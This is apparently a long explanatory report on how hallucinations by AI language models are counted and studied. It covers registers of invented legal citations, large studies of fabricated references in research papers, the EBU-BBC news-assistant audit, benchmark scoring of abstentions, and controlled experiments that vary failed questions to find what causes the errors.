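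The two men are judging by different standards. One considers two thousand cases few compared with all the documents filed in the world's courts, while the other expected the problem to disappear and so considers a hundred UK entries many. Neither knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no invented material, which is the number that would settle the matter.

Lee's total is also looser than Charlotin's. It mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors with related incidents of false citation, and he warns that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly. He counts research entries, which may not all be separate judgments. *SRA v Kumar* is one of the better-supported entries. A disciplinary tribunal struck a lawyer off the Register of Foreign Lawyers in August 2026, and the lawyer admitted using AI and had used it again after the first errors came to light.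 A weaker entry in Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) describes an incident that the Guardian reported but for which he had not found a judgment.

His list grew from 76 to 100 entries in the eight weeks from early September to late October. His readers send him judgments, and a larger readership will find more of them, so this growth may not mean that errors are becoming more frequent.

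By Lee's provisional count, 64% of the 100 entries involve people representing themselves, 18% involve lawyers or their firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. He counts lawyers who represent themselves in the first group. Employment tribunals account for 24% of entries and the High Court for 17%. Lee says the figures describe his collection and do not establish which group errs more often. The same percentages could arise because people without a lawyer use AI more, or because their opponents are quicker to check citations.

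To supply the missing denominator, Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. According to their abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), they found no spike in invalid case citations, with about 6% of case citations defective in every year, including the years before chatbots.

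This result is evidence against a large rise in fake citations, but it is compatible with everything in the registers. Out of a million citations, about 60,000 would be defective anyway. Adding a thousand invented ones would raise the share from 6.0% to 6.1%, which nobody would notice. Sobel and his co-authors offer the high rate of human error as one reason they found no spike. Their data also end in 2025, while well over half of the cases in Charlotin's register date from 2026.

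An old-fashioned citation error, such as a wrong page number, usually still leads the reader to a real case, but *Varghese* was ChatGPT's invention. For a few days it became harder to recognize as a fake, because Judge Castel had attached the invented opinion to his ruling as a warning, and both Westlaw and Lexis took in its full text and added links, some of them to other fake cases. They soon replaced the text with an image. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, and it did so to describe the danger. Unlike Castel, a British tribunal judge on Lee's list left the names of suspected fakes out of the published decision, in case a language model picked them up.

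### Invented citations of unknown origin

On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith* (322 Neb. 892), a criminal appeal in which the brief cited two nonexistent cases. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that the cases were fictitious and that she had not checked them properly. She could not explain where they came from, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief.

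The court removed the fake citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine how the fakes arose, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. Her denial doesn't prove that AI played no part, since she may not have known how a colleague or a piece of software had produced the text.

Axis Intelligence, which publishes a tracker of failures by language models, nevertheless listed *State v. Smith* among 48 documented incidents and named generative AI as the system at fault. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial. Axis's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin, so it should not have listed the case. Axis screens its entries by matching text and by having a model find an exact quotation in the source, but it also allows editors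 to enter records by hand. Newsroom America could not tell which step had failed. Finding an exact quotation confirms that the words are in the judgment, but not that they support the label.

In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal before the Nebraska Supreme Court, a brief contained numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations and quotations. The opposing party asserted that generative AI had produced them. The court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline.

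The origin of a fake citation matters little to a court. Sobel, Liu and Park argue that AI inventions do not differ in form from other citation errors, and that courts should therefore not treat an error differently because a machine made it. But a fake citation is evidence about the reliability of language models only if a model produced it. Judges have no duty to determine whether one did, so registers built from judgments will always contain some entries in which a model's involvement is a guess.

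### Invented references in research papers

Citations are much easier to check on a large scale in research papers than in court filings, because nearly every paper has a reference list and large indexes cover most of the works cited. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles.

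Their software first looked up each title in an index built from two scholarly databases, and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, such as news articles. After the software had repaired badly extracted titles and searched again, 1.54% remained unmatched. A final search of Google Scholar found some of those.

Many of the remaining references were probably real works that no index covered, so Zhao and colleagues used the unmatched share from before the spread of chatbots as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models. If 10 references in 1,000 had gone unmatched in 2021 and 14 in 1,000 in 2025, they would put the invented share at 4 in 1,000.

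By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which specializes in social science and law. The four collections would gain an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. This total is approximate because it extrapolates the trend over the last four months of the year and relies on a 10% sample of PubMed Central.

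The method can't identify any particular reference as a model's invention. It also assumes that the normal level of failure stayed the same, which would be wrong if, say, authors had started citing more obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues also found that arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports their explanation.

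Most of the affected papers had only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1. Authors seem to be accepting a model's suggestions, most of them genuine, without checking every one. A reviewer who checks two or three references from such a paper will probably find nothing wrong. Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv papers with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

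Maxim Topaz and colleagues used a stricter test in a letter to The Lancet in May 2026. They covered biomedical papers from January 1, 2023, to February 18, 2026, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. They checked the 97.1 million references that carried a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) explains that a reference counted as fabricated only if its identifier led to a different work and its title appeared in none of the major databases. The team found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the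 first seven weeks of 2026.

Both studies found that the problem is growing, but their figures for its size differ greatly. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from references without an identifier. A model may invent a paper without inventing a DOI for it, and Topaz and colleagues would not have checked such a reference. Their count is better evidence that particular references are fake, while the estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the full extent of the problem. Topaz and colleagues also allow for causes other than language models, including paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers).

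Smaller studies in which people checked the suspect references by hand found the same rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one doubtful reference, and manual checks confirmed an invented reference in 295 of them (10%). Of these, 20 were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The checks confirmed an invented reference in about one in 18 papers with a single flagged reference and in every paper with nine or more.

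Without the manual check, they would have reported ten times as many bad papers. The count of 295 is still a minimum, because the software mainly checked references to papers from arXiv and the field's own conferences. They caution that a fake reference doesn't prove the paper's author used a language model, since people also copy references from Google Scholar and other sources that may already contain fakes.

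In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 464 suspected invented references. Manual checks confirmed 30 of them, in 14 papers. These appeared only in the most recent papers. At the field's SIGCSE technical symposium, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 confirmed references combined the title of a real paper with a list of prominent researchers who had not written it. Zhao and colleagues, who checked references by matching titles, would have counted it as genuine.

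Faulty software can also make citations look fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its earlier claim that 17% of the citations in a set of survey papers about AI could not be traced. A second check found that the software used to read the PDF files had caused the apparent fabrications. It had joined identifiers to the words that followed, dropped the spaces in titles and mistaken pieces of tables for references.

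Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references, 71 of which they had confirmed by hand to be genuine. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71. In any large collection, where nearly all references are genuine, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the fabricated references. Counts from companies that sell detectors therefore need particular care. GPTZero, one such company, reported more than 50 fabricated references in submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 and 100 in papers that another, NeurIPS, had accepted in 2025. Those counts show that fabricated references get past reviewers at leading conferences, but a company looking for examples has less reason to report how many papers had none.

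All these studies look for citations to works that do not exist. Zhao and colleagues believe that citations to real works for claims those works do not contain are more common, but there is not yet a reliable way to count them.

### Incident databases

Some registers record incidents of all kinds of harm from AI, with false statements as one cause among many. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts reports from the public. Its editors decide whether a report describes harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part, so they exclude false answers that led to neither. They group reports about the same event under one number, so ten news stories about *Mata v. Avianca* count as one incident.

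The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts news articles into three categories. An article may describe an incident, in which harm occurred, or a hazard, in which harm plausibly could occur, or it may provide background, which the monitor calls "complementary information". AI generates the summaries and the reasons for each classification.

The OECD's October 2025 entry *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines*, which combines five articles, shows how loose the grouping can be. Two of the articles, from The Independent and AOL, have nearly the same headline, about people who use ChatGPT for legal advice and win. The monitor's software classed another, from AzerNews, as complementary information because it reported only good outcomes. Yet the monitor counts the whole entry as one incident, although its summary refers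 to sanctions and fines in multiple cases. Charlotin would give each of those decisions its own row.

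## Audits and question sets that count right answers as well as wrong ones

Researchers can calculate an error rate from an audit or a fixed question set, but not from a register. The rate depends on which questions they choose and how they grade the answers.

### How the EBU and BBC ran their audit

The EBU and BBC began with a long list of news questions that audiences had typed into search boxes. They picked the 30 questions on which the most broadcasters had published something an assistant could use, regardless of difficulty. The list included "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Coordinating 22 broadcasters took time, so the organizers fixed the list well in advance, and few of the stories were still breaking when the assistants answered. Assistants handle breaking news badly, so the audit may understate how often they get it wrong.

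Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, staff at each broadcaster put every question to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, starting a new chat each time. Most translated the questions into their own language. They also asked the assistant to use their own broadcaster's sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test so the assistants could read their pages.

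The Finnish broadcaster Yle ran the test in both Finnish and Swedish, which brought the total to 23 sets of 120 answers, or 2,760 answers. The organizers excluded refusals, failed attempts and answers that no journalist was free to grade, which left 2,709.

The 271 journalists who graded the answers did so without seeing the assistants' names. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". The journalists judged each answer by the facts as they stood on the day the assistant gave it. Project teams then reviewed every significant issue to confirm that there was clear evidence for it. This review does more to remove false alarms than to find errors the journalists missed.

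The graders worked for broadcasters, which have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their reporting. The EBU and BBC published the findings with a call for regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names keeps graders from favoring one, but they could still be too strict with all four.

### Results by assistant and by question

Some 81% of answers had a fault of some kind, including the 45% with at least one significant issue. The table breaks down the significant issues. Its last column, calculated from the published counts, leaves out misquotations.

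| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had the most answers with a significant issue but the fewest with a seriously wrong fact. Its total is high because it often cited no source, or cited one that did not support the claim. It also misquoted people more than the others. Among answers with direct quotations, 20% of Gemini's had significant errors in the quotations, compared with 4% of Copilot's. When misquotations count as inaccuracies, all four assistants have inaccuracy rates between 18% and 22%, so the audit gives little reason to prefer one for accuracy.

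The choice of question made a much bigger difference. The journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Auditors who asked 30 questions like the World Cup one would have reported a far lower rate for the same assistants.

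Some errors were easy to spot, as when Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Others were stated with misplaced confidence. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception that might come from science fiction films, although two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, which included extra ones that some broadcasters added.

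The BBC had run a smaller audit of the same four assistants in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. With samples of this size, chance is unlikely to explain the first drop but could easily explain the second. The questions had also changed, and the BBC had used paid versions of three of the assistants the first time. The comparison therefore suggests that the answers improved overall, but it is weak evidence that they became more accurate.

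The results soon went out of date. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the test, but OpenAI had replaced that model with GPT-5 by the time the EBU and BBC published the results on October 21, 2025. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. That would be expensive as long as journalists have to read every answer.

### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

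The AI startup Oumi used software, which can grade answers faster than journalists can, to audit Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the summaries, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

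The questions came from SimpleQA, a public set with known answers. Oumi's program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the Overview, converted it to text and downloaded the passages that the Overview cited. GPT-5 then judged whether the Overview contained the correct answer. Oumi's model HallOumi++ checked each of the Overview's sentences against the cited passages.

The share of Overviews with the correct answer rose from 85% to 91%, but their sources became less useful for checking them. The Decoder reported that the linked sources did not fully support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

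Neither result measures the share of Overviews that were free of errors. An Overview could answer the question correctly, add a false detail and still count among the 91%. A sentence that the cited passages don't support may still be true. Oumi also had to assume that Gemini worked from the cited passages, although Google may have supplied it with other text.

People at Oumi checked the software's verdicts by hand on only a small sample. For 25 accurate Overviews, the support checker raised no false alarms and missed about 3% of the problems. Oumi sells tools for building such checkers, so it benefits from showing that they find many problems.

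Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. It prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own revision, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has fact-checked answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on the two sets. A three-point difference is small, but when 91% of answers are correct, it equals a third of the error rate.

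Google's point about unusual questions is more serious, because press coverage treated the audit as a measure of everyday searches. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) recounts that the Times combined the error rate with Google's five trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces an Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question, when many people search only to find a website.

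### Error rates from ChatGPT conversations

AI companies can see what their users ask, so they are best placed to estimate everyday error rates. OpenAI has published several figures, which differ in what they count.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 9.6% of the model's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) concluded that roughly one response in ten could contain a hallucination, which does not follow because a response usually contains several claims.

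OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, released that December, on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. With web search on, 0.8% of claims were wrong, and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. According to stephenvantran.pages.dev's *GPT‑5.2* (2025), the average without search was 10.9%. GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than GPT-5 Thinking without search (12.7% against 16.8%) but worse with it (8.8% against 7.3%).

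In 2026, OpenAI also tested its models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each response. For example, if each response contained 10 claims, and each claim independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, 18.3% of responses would contain an error. If that chance fell by a quarter, to 1.5%, but responses grew to 13 claims, 17.8% would still contain an error.

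OpenAI used flagged conversations again to test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and found substantially fewer errors than with its predecessor. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use. The conversations are in effect a private error log, which OpenAI chose because earlier models had failed on them.

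Some reports give only the improvement, without the error rates behind it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-risk prompts in medicine, law and finance. That could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 1% to just under 0.5%, and the risk to a patient would be very different in each case.

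Even a representative sample of conversations is hard to grade. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on such a sample, its estimates suggested the model fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company suspected false alarms caused by the software that removes personal details from conversations. That is plausible, since a grader who cannot see a name the user supplied may think the model invented it.

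### How compilers choose questions about facts

A fixed question set avoids the privacy problem and lets outsiders compare models from different companies. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, has about 4,000 questions with short answers. Because leading models already did very well on older sets, OpenAI kept a question only if at least one of several answers from its models at the time was wrong. Because of this selection, a SimpleQA score doesn't measure how often a model errs on ordinary questions.

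In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 answered 46% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 49% wrongly, and the October version answered 44% correctly and 52% wrongly. Google's Overviews later got 91% of the same questions right. Both the models and the task differ, because an Overview can draw on web pages, while SimpleQA was designed to test what a model remembers.

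*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating, Cameron and Hill-Smith of the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a larger set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. This made it practical to produce thousands of specialist questions, though they are very different from what most people ask a chatbot.

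Google has since built a broader benchmark that also covers questions about images and the use of search. Google's own model leads the ranking. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, the benchmark records how often a model hedges but does not test rapidly changing information, which was one of the weakest areas in the EBU-BBC audit.

### Ways of scoring abstentions

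Scoring rules that treat abstentions differently from wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 60% | 55% |
| Errors per attempt | 40% | 8% |
| Score if each wrong answer costs a point | 20 | 50 |

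Model A has higher accuracy, but Model B does better on the other two measures. More generally, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, A scores 60 − 40k and B scores 55 − 5k, so B is ahead whenever k is greater than 1/7. Someone who wants ideas and will check them might set k near zero and choose A. For a question about a drug dose, a wrong answer could do far more harm than a right one does good, so B would be the better choice.

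If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a guess raises the score on average only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, any guess that might be right raises the score on average. Kalai and colleagues consider this incentive to guess one cause of confident errors.

No single score is enough to judge a model. If the score is right answers minus wrong ones, a model that abstains on all 100 questions gets zero, and so does one that gets 50 right and 50 wrong. If the score is accuracy on attempted questions, a model that answers one question correctly and abstains on the other 99 gets 100%.

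Longer work needs a different scoring rule because it contains many claims. The benchmark pages of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describe a legal test with 120 private tasks, in which a document gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

### Scores in late 2026

AA-Omniscience adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, then scales the total so that a perfect score is 100 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The best model at its launch in November 2025 scored 4.8, which means it gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra later led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

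In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the set with version 1.1, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads. At its highest setting, the model answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly, and that the other 9% are abstentions and partial answers.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. For Fable 5.2 this is about 12 out of 21, or 57%, so when it fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it abstains. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%.

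The Gemini models resemble Model B in the example above. Their 4% rate means they are wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's share. But they also answer fewer questions correctly. They can't have got more than about 66% right, because their net scores would then be among the top three, and Fable 5.2 holds all three places at different settings. Users who especially want to avoid wrong answers might still prefer Gemini.

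LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, has the next-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still keep this rate low by abstaining from the rest.

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* instead describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers. Under that description, the figures it gives for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%, would add up to 142%. By Artificial Analysis' definition, the model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions, which fits its net score of 13.

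### Faulty answer keys and aging scores

A wrong answer key marks a correct answer as an error. If 3% of the keys in a set are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%. This hardly matters when models fail half the questions, but it matters more as they improve, because faulty keys account for a growing share of the recorded errors.

Checking answer keys against a standard source helps only if the source is right. Hacks/Hackers notes that Google's newer benchmark treats Wikipedia as correct for questions that a model answers from memory. A model that repeats a mistake from Wikipedia would therefore get credit for it.

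Graded conversations have a similar limit. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria to grade answers about health, is approaching a "noise ceiling", the level at which flaws in a test hide any further improvement. OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test incorrectly.

Contamination can inflate scores if a model has seen the questions in training. Artificial Analysis published 600 of its original questions and kept the rest private. It compared the scores of 86 models on the two sets for version 1.1 and found that they were 0.2 points lower on average on the public questions. If many models had memorized the public questions, they should have scored higher on them. The same comparison is not possible for SimpleQA, because all its questions are public.

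Scores also become outdated when the tests change. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed. The scores of 44 for GPT-6 Astra and 67 for Fable 5.2 therefore come from different versions of the test, and the 23-point rise probably understates the improvement. A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, so a model's score may differ from one system card to the next.

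## Experiments that vary a failed question to find the cause

Audits and fixed question sets can measure how often a model fails, but they rarely reveal why. To find the cause, researchers take a question that a model failed, change one feature at a time and see which changes affect the answers.

Jim Salsman, a contributor to the Marcus-Davis log, informally varied a failed question. After logging a puzzle about three stacked boxes, he restated it without the boxes, asking for an order of the letters A, B and C in which C immediately follows A, and B comes before C. This is the same puzzle read from top to bottom, and the answer is BAC. ChatGPT answered ABC, so its mistake about the boxes may have had nothing to do with physical objects. But Salsman logged only one answer to each version, and ChatGPT might have answered differently on another try.

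### Turning the chocolate-bar puzzle into an experiment

Leivada logged a puzzle in which a chocolate bar and a candy cost €1.10 together and the bar costs €1 more than the candy. If the candy costs x, the bar costs x + 1, so 2x + 1 = 1.10 and the candy costs €0.05. The model kept answering €0.10. When Leivada challenged this answer, the model said both that the two items cost €1.10 together and that the bar alone cost more than €1.10.

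The mistake in this conversation could have several causes. The model may have subtracted €1 from €1.10 because that is the obvious calculation. It may have repeated a common wrong answer from its training data, since the puzzle is old and well known. Or something in Leivada's wording may have caused the mistake.

To separate these causes, an experimenter would first rewrite the puzzle as a template, in which two items cost T together and one costs D more than the other. The cheaper item costs (T − D)/2, whereas simple subtraction gives T − D. The experimenter can then change one feature at a time:

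| Version | Correct answer | What the model's answers would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | €0.05 | How often the model fails |
| New numbers: €1.50 together, bar costs €1.20 more | €0.15 | €0.30 suggests subtraction; €0.05 or €0.10 suggests an answer from memory |
| No trick: €1.10 together, bar costs €1 | €0.10 | €0.05 suggests memory of the famous puzzle; other errors suggest trouble with reading or arithmetic |
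| New names: a notebook and a pencil | €0.05 | A change in the success rate suggests that the wording matters |

Each version of the question needs many runs. If a model answers correctly in a share p of n runs, the standard error of that share (the typical size of its chance variation) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 60 runs and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. With that many runs per version, a rise from 20% to 80% would be strong evidence that the change mattered, but a rise of five points could easily be chance.

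The experimenter should also give every version to people who have not seen the puzzle before, since many people answer €0.10 too. If people and the model fail the original equally often, and both solve the version without the trick, they share a weakness. If only the model fails, the cause is probably how it works or what it learned. The experimenter can't get this comparison, the failure rate or the cause from a log entry.

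### New numbers and irrelevant details in school mathematics

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied this method to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the originals and the new versions. They also made harder versions with extra clauses and versions with a detail that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

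| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem with an irrelevant detail, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another problem gives the current prices of some school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower the year before. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

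Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate solution steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. The mistaken subtraction of the kiwis fits this idea, because in many school problems a number after "but" does need subtracting. The results with extra clauses are weaker evidence, because such clauses make a problem harder for anyone, and o1-preview did about as well with them as without them.

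The effect of new names and numbers is also less certain than it looks. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the model's scores on the new sets, as one would expect if the originals had leaked into training data. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easy numbers, nearly every model would have done worse on the new versions. However, Mirzadeh and colleagues had kept the new numbers in a similar range, and found that the two models they checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

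Desi Ivanova and two co-authors objected that Mirzadeh and colleagues' statistical test treated the score on the original questions as exact. A score based on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points when accuracy is near 90%, and several of the drops on the varied questions were not much larger than that. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. The objection hardly affects the results for questions with irrelevant details added, where GPT-4o lost 32 points.

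### The sibling problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, asked models one short question: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They wrote four versions with different numbers and ran each at least 30 times per model, with several kinds of instruction.

Averaged over all versions and instructions, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%. Most other models scored below 20%, and several never gave a right answer. Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters. The most common wrong answer was the number of sisters Alice has, which leaves out Alice herself. On the hardest versions, models gave this answer more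 often than the right one, so asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer would not have helped.

The best part of the design is a set of easier control questions about the same family. When Nezhurina and colleagues asked how many girls there were in total, the answer was again M + 1, but nearly all models got it right almost every time. The models could therefore read the problem, tell that Alice is a girl and add one. That left counting Alice among her brother's sisters as the suspected point of failure.

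The four versions differ in whether brothers or sisters come first as well as in the numbers, so they don't isolate the effect of the numbers. GPT-4o's results suggest that the numbers mattered more than the order. When the question also stated "Alice is female", GPT-4o was nearly always right in the versions with one or two sisters and did much worse in those with four or six, and each of these pairs has one version in each order. The added statement also raised the models' average score, although the pronoun "she" had already given the same information.

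Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, did better, but not uniformly. On a harder problem about counting cousins, o1-preview was right almost every time, while GPT-4o stayed below 20% and o1-mini was close to zero. On another problem, about overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview scored below 60% on one version and above 80% on another that differed by only one number. The scores of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, also varied widely across versions of the family problem.

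Publishing a template can make it less reliable for testing later models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after the first version of the problem was published, and Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that it did well on some versions because it had seen similar problems in training.

### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started with a cause and predicted which questions would fail, whereas the experiments on school problems and siblings started with questions and looked for causes afterward. Because models learn by predicting the next word, the researchers expected models to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

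One such task is decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing the order of a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if not. The method is the same in both cases, so a program that followed the rule would score equally well on each.

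GPT-4 also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. It correctly decoded the message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the letters had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, a shift over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

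McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected GPT-4 to do badly, because they couldn't study what makes errors more frequent if the model made none. Their percentages are therefore useful for comparing conditions but are a poor guide to everyday use. They derived their prediction from the training method before running the tests, so it is strong evidence about the cause.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up that tested OpenAI's o1, found large improvements but the same general pattern. This suggests that training for reasoning weakens the effect of likelihood without removing it, at least in the first reasoning models.

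### What people's results can add

Researchers sometimes assume how people would perform without testing them. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a school pupil who understood mathematics would not be expected to vary so much when only the names in a problem changed. That is plausible, but some of the irrelevant details they added to problems might mislead people too. One question asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The loaves cost $9 each and the muffins $3, so the difference is $60. Two models left out the donated items and answered $39. A pupil might do the same, assuming that a teacher wouldn't mention a donation without a reason. Researchers would have to give the question to pupils to learn whether the error comes from a weakness of models or an ambiguous question.

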